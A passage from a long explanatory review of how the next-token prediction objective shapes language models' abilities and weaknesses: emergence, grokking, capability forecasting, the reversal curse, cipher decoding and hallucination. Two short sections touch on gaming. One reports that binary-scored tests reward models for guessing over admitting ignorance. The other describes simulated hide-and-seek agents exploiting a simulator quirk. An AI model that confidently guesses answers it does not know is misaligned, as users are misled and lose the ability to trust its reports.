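Lu and colleagues conclude that many emergent abilities are really in-context learning. If so, induction heads, or something like them, would be the mechanism behind many test results. The timing doesn't fit well, because induction heads form early in training, even in two-layer models, while scores on MMLU or on math word problems start to rise only in much larger ones. In-context learning may be necessary for those tests, since the prompt has to convey the task, but the model must also have acquired something else, such as knowledge or arithmetic. However, Olsson and colleagues report that the same heads can match similar tokens as well as identical ones. That looser matching might improve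 as models get larger, which could explain part of the delay.

### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described an odd delay that they called "grokking". They trained small networks on arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, and held back some of the examples for testing. One network learned nearly all of its training examples in about 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the examples it hadn't seen.

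Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed the inner workings of a network that had grokked addition of this kind. The circuit for the general method had grown gradually while the test score was still poor. The score jumped only near the end, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. A researcher who knew which circuit to measure could have predicted the jump, but Nanda's team knew what to measure because they had already studied the finished network.

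Grokking happens when a network sees a small set of examples over and over, so the delay should matter less in pretraining, where most of the text is new. The experiments are evidence that a sudden change in a score can follow slow progress inside the network. They are weaker evidence that language models learn this way.

### Many small steps, one smooth curve

If skills arrive abruptly, it is puzzling that the total loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is the sum of a huge number of small steps. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which a network either has or lacks. They also assume that networks learn the most useful ones first, and that the share of tokens needing the k-th skill falls as a power of k:

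p(k) ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

If every skill saves the same amount of loss on the tokens that need it, the avoidable loss that remains after n skills is

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ 1/n^α

If each skill also takes up the same number of weights, a network twice as large learns twice as many skills, and the loss falls as a power law in the network's size. With α = 0.4, doubling the network removes about 24% of the avoidable loss.

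To check that this can happen, the team built a dataset of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a string of 100 ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones at three particular positions. By the formula, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally sooner for more common subtasks, while the average loss over all of them fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

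The researchers chose a dataset in which each subtask was close to all-or-nothing, as their theory assumed, because knowing two of the three positions doesn't help predict the answer. For ordinary text, they used the Pythia models, an open family all trained on the same text, and tracked the loss on about 10 million separate tokens. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but for most it fell over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on several skills at once, as a person's height depends on many genes. That explanation fits their theory, but skills that each improve gradually would produce the same pattern.

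According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training. A rival account in the same paper, in which models learn skills one after another, predicts that loss falls at the same rate with model size as with training, which seems closer to published results.

If the theory is even roughly right, when a skill appears depends on how often the text requires it and how many other skills are more useful and so are learned first, neither of which is in the formula for next-token prediction.

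### Finding steps that the average hides

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such steps directly. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It follows individual tokens instead of the average, and it divides each change in a token's loss among different directions of movement in the weights. A hiker's change in height over a few metres can be divided in the same way, into a part from walking north and a part from walking east. For each direction b,

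change in loss from b ≈ (slope along b) × (distance moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions along which the loss curved most sharply, then grouped together tokens whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction.

They tried this on a 9-million-parameter network learning to add three-digit numbers. In 347 + 589, the tens digit requires adding 4, 8 and the 1 carried from the units. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. About a third of the POLCA groups also had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the ordinary groups did. In a 40-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched patterns such as predicting "to" or "from"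 after the first clause of a sentence.

The 97% is the best result from many groups, and the researchers chose the labels for the English groups partly by hand. In the addition experiment, POLCA also used measurements from every 20 steps of training, which would take a great deal of compute for a large model. POLCA finds breakthroughs in a run that has already happened, so it can explain a smooth curve but doesn't predict how the curve will continue.

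### When easy and hard questions cancel out

A test score can also stay flat because larger models do better on some questions and worse on others. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. As model size increased, performance on hard questions fell and then recovered, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on easy questions began its second rise, around the model size where the overall score began to rise sharply.

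One hard question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy, and smaller models gave it an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse here than one that guesses.

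Some of this pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They called a question hard if the smaller models did badly on it. Models might become more confident as they grow, before they know any more, and they might tend to make the same guesses. The questions they happen to guess right would then be labelled easy, and performance on them would seem to improve, while the others would be labelled hard, and performance on them would seem to get worse. The negation example suggests that the sorting doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it is only one question.

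Wu and Lo also use the pattern for forecasting. They fit separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the take-off point, then average the two curves and convert the result into accuracy. They report that this captured the rise well on three datasets. However, they used the scores of all the models to locate the take-off point, and a real forecaster wouldn't know where it was.

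### The same recipe, with different luck

Frequency and size still don't fully determine what a particular network will learn. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one-layer networks never generalised, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared with three layers. Above that minimum size, whether a network learned the general method depended partly on chance.

A grammar experiment in the same study shows the role of chance more clearly. The networks had to turn statements into questions, such as "The bird can sing" into "Can the bird sing?" This example fits two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on "The bird that can sing will fly", for which the second gives "Can the bird that sing will fly?" All the training questions fit both rules, although other sentences in the training text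 supported one or the other.

Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored close to 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently. All the six-layer networks had the same objective, mix of sentences and number of weights.

Very small differences at the start of training can change the outcome. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. Havlík compares this to the weather, which follows fixed laws but is extremely sensitive to starting conditions. On that comparison, the share of runs that learn a skill is more like the climate. Researchers can estimate it by training many networks, but a company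 that trains its largest model only once sees just one outcome.

### Moving the threshold to a smaller model

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model is still guessing, because a flat line of scores gives no sign of where it will turn upwards. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get around this by finetuning small models on the task. A finetuned model starts to beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss, so a weaker model can already show the turn. The more examples the researchers use, the further the turn moves. They describe its position E, in pretraining loss, as

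E = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without finetuning.

The team fitted this formula using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the real one. They then left out the later copies to see how early they could forecast it. The forecast worked with 4.3 times less computing than the first successful model needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a grammar-judgment test, and 1.9 times less on a test of everyday knowledge.

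A margin of 0.1 nats is fairly generous. Lowering a 1-billion-parameter model's loss from 2.53 to 2.43 takes about 2.3 times as much compute, according to the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, and that is as large as the lead on the grammar test. The forecasts based on all the copies were often off by much less than 0.1 nats. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but the smaller models already had some success on the tasks it used.

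Snell and colleagues also used their method to predict how large a LLaMA 2 model would have to be to begin solving the problems in a difficult programming test. The existing models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of them. The researchers estimated that it would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast is hard to check because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size. The researchers don't know why the method works. Finetuning might speed up a change that was going to happen anyway, or it might bring out an ability that was already there.

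### How well forecasts do

Even when models are past the guessing stage, their scores often don't follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, were too noisy to read or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. One test of everyday knowledge gave a clean curve in one study and an erratic one in another, which had used fewer answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

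Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a model's test scores instead of looking for a formula. The network uses the scores from the first 20% of a training run, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. The comparison favoured the curves, because the researchers gave them the true average loss at each future point.

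Average loss was a poor predictor. On eight of ten standard tests, a version of the forecaster given no losses beat one given only the average. The version given the losses on individual tokens beat both on all ten. Two models can have the same average loss but different abilities, because one may be a little worse at everything and the other much worse at a few things. However, Hu and colleagues are extending a curve that has already begun, which is easier than predicting an ability before training starts.

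Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use individual tokens, but from worked solutions to hard problems. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the key steps when it reads them. The team combined 80 such measurements to rank 18 models on tests it had not used to choose the combination. Their ranking scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is random, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. The measurements also roughly halved the error in forecasting accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training compute.

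In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training. They used thousands of open models to fit a boundary that 98% of scores should fall below, then checked it on models released later. On four of six tests, the share below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%, but on difficult mathematics, newer models repeatedly scored above it. Across all six tests, the boundary missed its 98% target by 2.2 points on average, a modest improvement over the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores compute.

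Mathematics scores are hard to predict partly because training continues after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. A better way to train on mathematics can therefore raise scores without more pretraining compute, and a formula fitted to earlier models can't account for a method invented later.

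### What a known loss leaves open

A developer who knows the objective and has trained some smaller models can usually forecast a larger model's loss, though even this takes care. When Lourie and colleagues tried four combinations of training settings at each model size, they could not see a scaling law. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Small models are so sensitive to settings such as the learning rate that a few bad choices can hide the trend.

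Lourie and colleagues add that models trained on the same data to the same loss match even on capabilities that are hard to know in advance, so a developer can test one model and expect similar results from another. This doesn't hold for every skill in every run. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with 80 partly reset copies of a language model, the copies' training losses had a smooth distribution with one peak, while their results on MMLU fell into separate clusters.

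The objective and the loss aren't enough to forecast a particular ability. Researchers also need a test for the ability, some sign of it in weaker models, such as success after finetuning or a high probability on the right steps, and a training method that stays much the same. All of these forecasts began with a task that someone had already chosen to measure. Snell's method can estimate when a model will begin to solve programming problems because there are problems with known answers to finetune on, but it can't be used for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

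## Which weaknesses come from the prediction objective itself?

The training objective is a poor guide to which abilities a model will gain, but researchers have used it to predict some of the mistakes models make. Critics have also blamed it for mistakes with other causes. If a weakness comes from next-token prediction, it should shrink when researchers change the objective but keep the training text and the network the same. Few experiments isolate the objective this way, so much of the evidence tracks how a weakness changed as models grew or as developers trained them further.

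### A suspicion that a larger model dispelled

It would be premature to blame the prediction objective for one of GPT-3's failures, because the model's design could also be the cause. On the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word such as "bank" means the same in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected either the left-to-right design, in which the model reads each word without seeing what follows, or the objective of predicting the next token. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions.

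Wei and colleagues note that the largest PaLM model later did better than chance with the same objective and the same left-to-right design. PaLM's training text was also different, so size may not be the whole explanation. Next-token prediction may still make this skill harder to learn, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning it.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out which tasks the prediction objective should make difficult. A model that predicts text has to favour likely text. They expected this tendency to affect even mechanical tasks, where it shouldn't matter how likely the answer sounds.

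One of their tasks was decoding shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 places, called rot-13, to hide puzzle hints online. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13% correctly when the answer was a jumble, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", although decoding takes the same steps in both cases.

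McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. It matters when the model is unsure of the letters. In a test from *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the correct answer said that some people's names were "chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose that, in the model's reading, "chanted" fit the letters 20 times as well as "changed", but "changed" was 100 times as likely in that sentence. The model would then favour "changed" by 5 to 1.

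Language models also do worse on rare tasks. The most common shift ciphers in web text move each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts, but less than 3% for every other shift. Given a message with a 12-place shift that should have decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

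McCoy and colleagues claim only that such cases are harder for language models, not impossible. They add that any system that models text would probably favour likely answers, and any system that learns from examples would probably do better on common tasks. So these effects come from learning the statistics of text, and other objectives that teach a model those statistics might also produce them.

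In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It had much less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models did. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though using the second letters took far more tokens. But when the researchers made the sorting task harder, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

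*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports newer figures for counting letters, another task McCoy's team used. Six models together were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two of them, both Claude models, made no mistakes either way. This experiment didn't vary how likely the answers were as text, so the preference for likely text may well remain. But a model that works through a word letter by letter has little uncertainty about the answer, so the preference has little effect. The preference therefore looks like a lasting effect of pretraining, even though it causes fewer and fewer errors on short tasks like these.

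### Facts that run one way

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they were trained on. They finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways with the description always before the name. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For other facts, where the name came first in training, the model was given the description and assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

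Next-token prediction could explain this failure. When a sentence gives the title of a piece before its composer, the model has to predict the composer from the title, but never the reverse. It can therefore reach a low loss by storing the link in only one direction. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure came from what they had learned in training, not from an inability to make the inference.

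*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) provides evidence that the objective matters. It compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but a new method of finetuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Changing the training text can also help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed, with names kept intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added only empty statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", without adding reversed facts or changing the objective. A model with 1 billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals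 to 50%. For a simplified one-layer network, they prove that gradient descent tends towards the simplest weights that fit the training facts, and that with the added statements, those weights also contain the reversed facts.

Researchers disagree about whether models that don't write from left to right have the reversal curse. Diffusion language models fill in the blanks of a text in flexible order, so they should have less trouble with reversal. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that one such model didn't have the problem on invented facts about people's relationships, but *DiffER* (2026) finds that diffusion models still have it. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes another cause, which is that networks represent the same concept inconsistently, for instance when it is the subject of one sentence and the object of another. So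 the objective contributes to the reversal curse but isn't sufficient to produce it.

The gap is much smaller in recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reversed questions about 74%. Letting it reason first reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had stored a link that worked in both directions but had trouble retrieving it.

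These results don't show that GPT-5 would learn the reverse of a fact from a sentence that states it in only one order, because large models' training text often states well-known facts in both orders. The original weakness probably remains for facts that appear in only one order, though more data and reasoning have hidden much of it.

### The first step of a path

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle to show that next-token training can fail on a task with a simple solution. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, which form a star with several separate arms extending from a centre. It also receives the centre and the end point of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that end point.

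Suppose the arms are 5→8→2→7 and 5→3→9→4, and the goal is 4. The answer is 5, 3, 9, 4. The only difficult part is choosing between 8 and 3 at the start. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from 4, since only one link leads into each number on the way back to the centre, 5.

As in pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the true text before it, a method called teacher forcing. Once it has the 5 and the 3, it can find the 9 by looking up where 3 leads. The model soon learns this lookup and gets every later point right without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements.

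After that, only the first choice still produces a useful training signal, and a partly correct method doesn't improve the guess at that choice. If working backwards takes five steps and the network can try ten operations at each, there are 100,000 combinations, only one of which works. The same obstacle stopped Avida's programs from evolving EQU when nothing simpler earned a reward.

The networks trained on 200,000 puzzles until they solved all of them, but on new puzzles of the same size they were right only as often as if they had picked an arm at random, about 20% of the time with five arms. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network. When the researchers asked for the path in reverse order, starting from the goal, the networks learned the task. The researchers also hid the earlier part of the answer during training, so that a network had to predict all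 the points without the lookup. This worked on some of the easier stars, but in most cases the networks couldn't learn even the training puzzles.

The training method changed while the text and the networks stayed the same, which is good evidence that teacher forcing caused the failure. It is less clear how far the failure extends beyond the puzzle. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) made the puzzle learnable with ordinary next-token training through small changes, such as blanking out some tokens of the answer or listing each arm's links in order, though still mixed with links from the other arms. Frydenlund argues that the true text so far gives the network too much help, which keeps it from learning the backward search in pieces. The changes worked on small stars but often failed on larger ones.

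In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise one enormous star instead of reading a new one in each prompt. With next-token training, the networks then found paths to end points whose full paths they had never seen. The researchers found that the networks had arranged the points into something like a map, where distance reflects the number of links between two points. The networks can then find a path by simple navigation instead of a long chain of lookups. For the large stars, training on every link in both directions was important because of the reversal curse.

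Adding a second objective can also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks that also learned to predict their own next internal state solved close to 100% of the star puzzles.

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhymes before writing the lines that led to them, so a model whose training began with next-token prediction can plan in some cases. A model that can write notes before it answers can also get around the difficulty in the star puzzle by first listing the path backwards from the goal, which next-token training teaches easily. The failure is a real effect of the objective, but it applies to tasks where the model must make a hard choice immediately and the earlier parts of the answer make the later parts easy to predict.

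*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar effect in tasks with many good answers. One example is writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before the question, although the question comes first on the page. In an abstract version, the network saw groups of three symbols, two "siblings" followed by their "parent", and had to produce new groups that fitted the same hidden family tree. The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training examples and different from one another.

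On four tasks of this kind, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model produced more original answers and copied fewer training examples when it was trained to predict several tokens at once. Next-token training also worked, but less well for the same amount of data. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore call it inefficient on these tasks, whereas it failed completely on the star puzzle. The tasks are tiny and artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how original a large model's jokes or research ideas will be.

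### Guessing a birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None got the title or the year right. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause such plausible inventions, called hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text were true.

A model trained to predict text can give false birthdays even when it predicts well. When a web page begins to state someone's birthday, a date nearly always follows, and "I don't know" hardly ever does. A model with no information about the person's birthday can therefore minimise its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates. A date drawn from those probabilities will be wrong 364 times out of 365, although the model has predicted the text as well as it could. Its probabilities are calibrated, which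 means that things it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how often a calibrated model will make facts up. If one in five mentions of a birthday is the only mention of that birthday, then about one in five further mentions would give a birthday that the text doesn't contain. A calibrated model that mentions birthdays as often as the text does therefore has to make up about one in five of them.

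However, the proof uses an unusual definition of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the proof counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. Under this definition, a model that learned from Wikipedia would not be hallucinating if it repeated a false sentence from Wikipedia, but it would be if it produced a true sentence missing from Wikipedia.

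The analysis by Kalai and colleagues doesn't rely on next-token prediction, so a different way of learning the same distribution of text wouldn't remove the problem. It doesn't explain why hallucinations persist after post-training, which could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. They put much of the blame on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

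They propose that tests state a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. Changing the scoring would reward a model for declining to guess without changing how it was pretrained.

Models also give some false answers about facts they have learned. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could complete 95 to 98% of the Wikipedia facts when given the text that originally preceded them. For 26 to 34% of the facts, though, the models couldn't answer questions reliably without reasoning, and for 11 to 12% they still failed with reasoning. Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones even when the model had stored them. The birthday argument is about facts that the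 model couldn't have learned, so it doesn't explain these failures. Pretraining encourages a model to guess when it lacks a fact, but post-training and the way developers score tests help determine whether the chatbot still guesses.

### Do small errors add up?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models that write one token at a time can't be reliable over long outputs. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, all n tokens are right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500, about a page of text. The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions describe real models.

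*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that the error rate is constant. Some tokens determine something important, such as which method to use in a proof, while grammar and context nearly determine many of the others. If only 10 of the 500 tokens have a 1% chance of error and the rest have almost none, the chance of getting them all right is about 90%.

Training on next tokens doesn't have to make errors grow with length either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that the usual loss can avoid this growth entirely if the network can represent the true distribution of the text. When it can't, errors may grow, and any efficient algorithm can improve on next-token prediction only by a limited amount.

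The argument's most important assumption is that a mistake is permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this explicitly in its own version of the argument, where later tokens never undo an earlier error. The assumption is reasonable if the output has to match a reference text word for word, but wrong for a model that can notice a bad line in a program, delete it and write another. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar point when they separate compounding error from the failure on the star puzzle. A model that usually predicts well can recover from a mistake if something checks its work and lets it go back, but checking doesn't help a model that never learned to choose the right arm.

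Suppose a 500-token task consists of ten steps of 50 tokens. At 1% error per token, each step has a 60.5% chance of being right the first time. If the model tests every step and can try it up to five times, the chance of finishing the whole task correctly depends on how many bad attempts the test catches:

| Checking | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Catches 9 bad attempts in 10 | 50% |
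| Catches every bad attempt | 91% |

The error rate per token is the same in every row, so LeCun's argument is strongest for work that is hard to check, where a mistake may look correct and affect everything after it.

Pretraining can also fail to teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. With teacher forcing, a model never continues from its own mistakes, so it practices recovering only if the training text includes recoveries. The networks trained on shortest routes through Manhattan lacked this practice and handled detours badly. Developers can provide it in post-training, for instance by rewarding a model when its final answer passes a check.

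By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens and each token has a 1% chance of being a permanent error, the chance of success is about 1 in 10^436. A 50% chance of success would require fewer than 7 permanent errors per million tokens. Agents don't need that accuracy on the first attempt, because they can run their code, read the error messages and rewrite the parts that failed.

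## Why do some narrow objectives give broad abilities and others narrow ones?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its objective was to win, which is as simple to state as predicting the next token. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Language models can add two numbers and answer questions, which AlphaZero can't do, and many can also play some chess.

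DeepMind used the same method for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could learn all three games, since shogi alone has about 10²⁴ times as many possible positions as chess. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game with the same objective and learning method, so the rules of the game determined which skills each network learned.

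Next-token prediction also produces narrow abilities when the training data is narrow. Othello-GPT had the same objective as a chatbot's base model, but its training data contained only Othello moves, so it can't write a sentence.

The usual explanation is that a system's range of abilities depends on what it has to learn to score well. "Win" and "predict the next token" are incomplete objectives until someone specifies the game or the text. The formula for a language model's loss is short, but the loss can be averaged over trillions of tokens of text. Knowing about the French Revolution helps predict many sentences on the web, but it doesn't help win a game of chess. If this explanation is right, changing the data or the environment should often change a system's abilities more than changing the objective does.

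### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders got +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so.

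| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 75 million later | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 10 million later | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first |
| 380 million in total | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
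| After that | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy. Riding a box worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even while standing on the box it was holding.

The reward stayed the same but became harder to earn. A shelter kept the hiders out of sight only until the seekers learned to use ramps. Each team's progress gave the other a new problem slightly beyond its current skills, much as the rewards for simpler functions gave Avida's programs intermediate steps. When Baker and colleagues kept the reward but made the surroundings less varied, fewer of the strategies appeared. Some hiders just ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

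The objective also mattered. The team trained agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which sounds like a broader aim than hiding. These agents moved the boxes a lot when only new box positions counted as unfamiliar, but much less when everything they could observe counted, because an agent can then find endless novelty without doing anything useful.

Even the hide-and-seek agents had a limited range of abilities. When the researchers trained them further on five new tasks, they learned faster and performed better on three than both untrained networks and agents trained to explore. But they were slightly slower than an untrained network at learning to build a shelter around a cylinder, although they had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. They also doubt that this environment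 would produce a seventh strategy, however long training continued.

### Rare characters that come in bursts

In-context learning gives language models much of their breadth, because it lets them take on tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested which features of the training data produce it. They used handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of text. They gave a small transformer eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and had it predict the label of a ninth.

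Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. But in some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the final character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label from those earlier examples. Both methods gave the right answer, so the objective didn't favour either. To find out which one a network had learned, the team tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels, where only the examples in the sequence could help.

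The networks learned to use the examples only when the training data was bursty and contained many different characters, each rare. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 made the networks rely more on the examples and less on memory. Ordinary text has both features. A name like Wollstonecraft is rare overall, but if it appears once in an article, it will probably appear again.

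In these experiments every character was equally common, and networks that were good at using the examples were bad at recalling labels from training. Language models can do both. The researchers therefore tried making some characters much more common than others, so that the frequency of the k-th most common was

p(k) ∝ 1/k^α

With 12,800 kinds of character and α = 1, the ten most common make up about 29% of all appearances, while the rarest appears about once in 128,000. Networks trained on this mixture memorised the common characters and still used the examples for new ones. Networks trained with α = 0 didn't memorise the characters, and those trained with a large α stopped using the examples. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, though the best value may differ for other networks and training methods.

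The architecture mattered too. Chan and colleagues trained two older kinds of network, matched in size to the transformer, on the same sequences, and neither did better than guessing on new characters. All of these experiments used the same objective, but whether a network could learn from examples depended on both the data and the architecture.

### The same loss, different text

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of language models to see how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on test questions, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answers a lower probability. The study changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the training text shifted the relationship substantially. Changing the architecture or tokenizer usually made only a small difference, and changing the model size, context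 length or optimizer settings made almost none. Larger models still reach a lower loss on general text, but they do about as well on the tests as smaller models with the same loss on general text.

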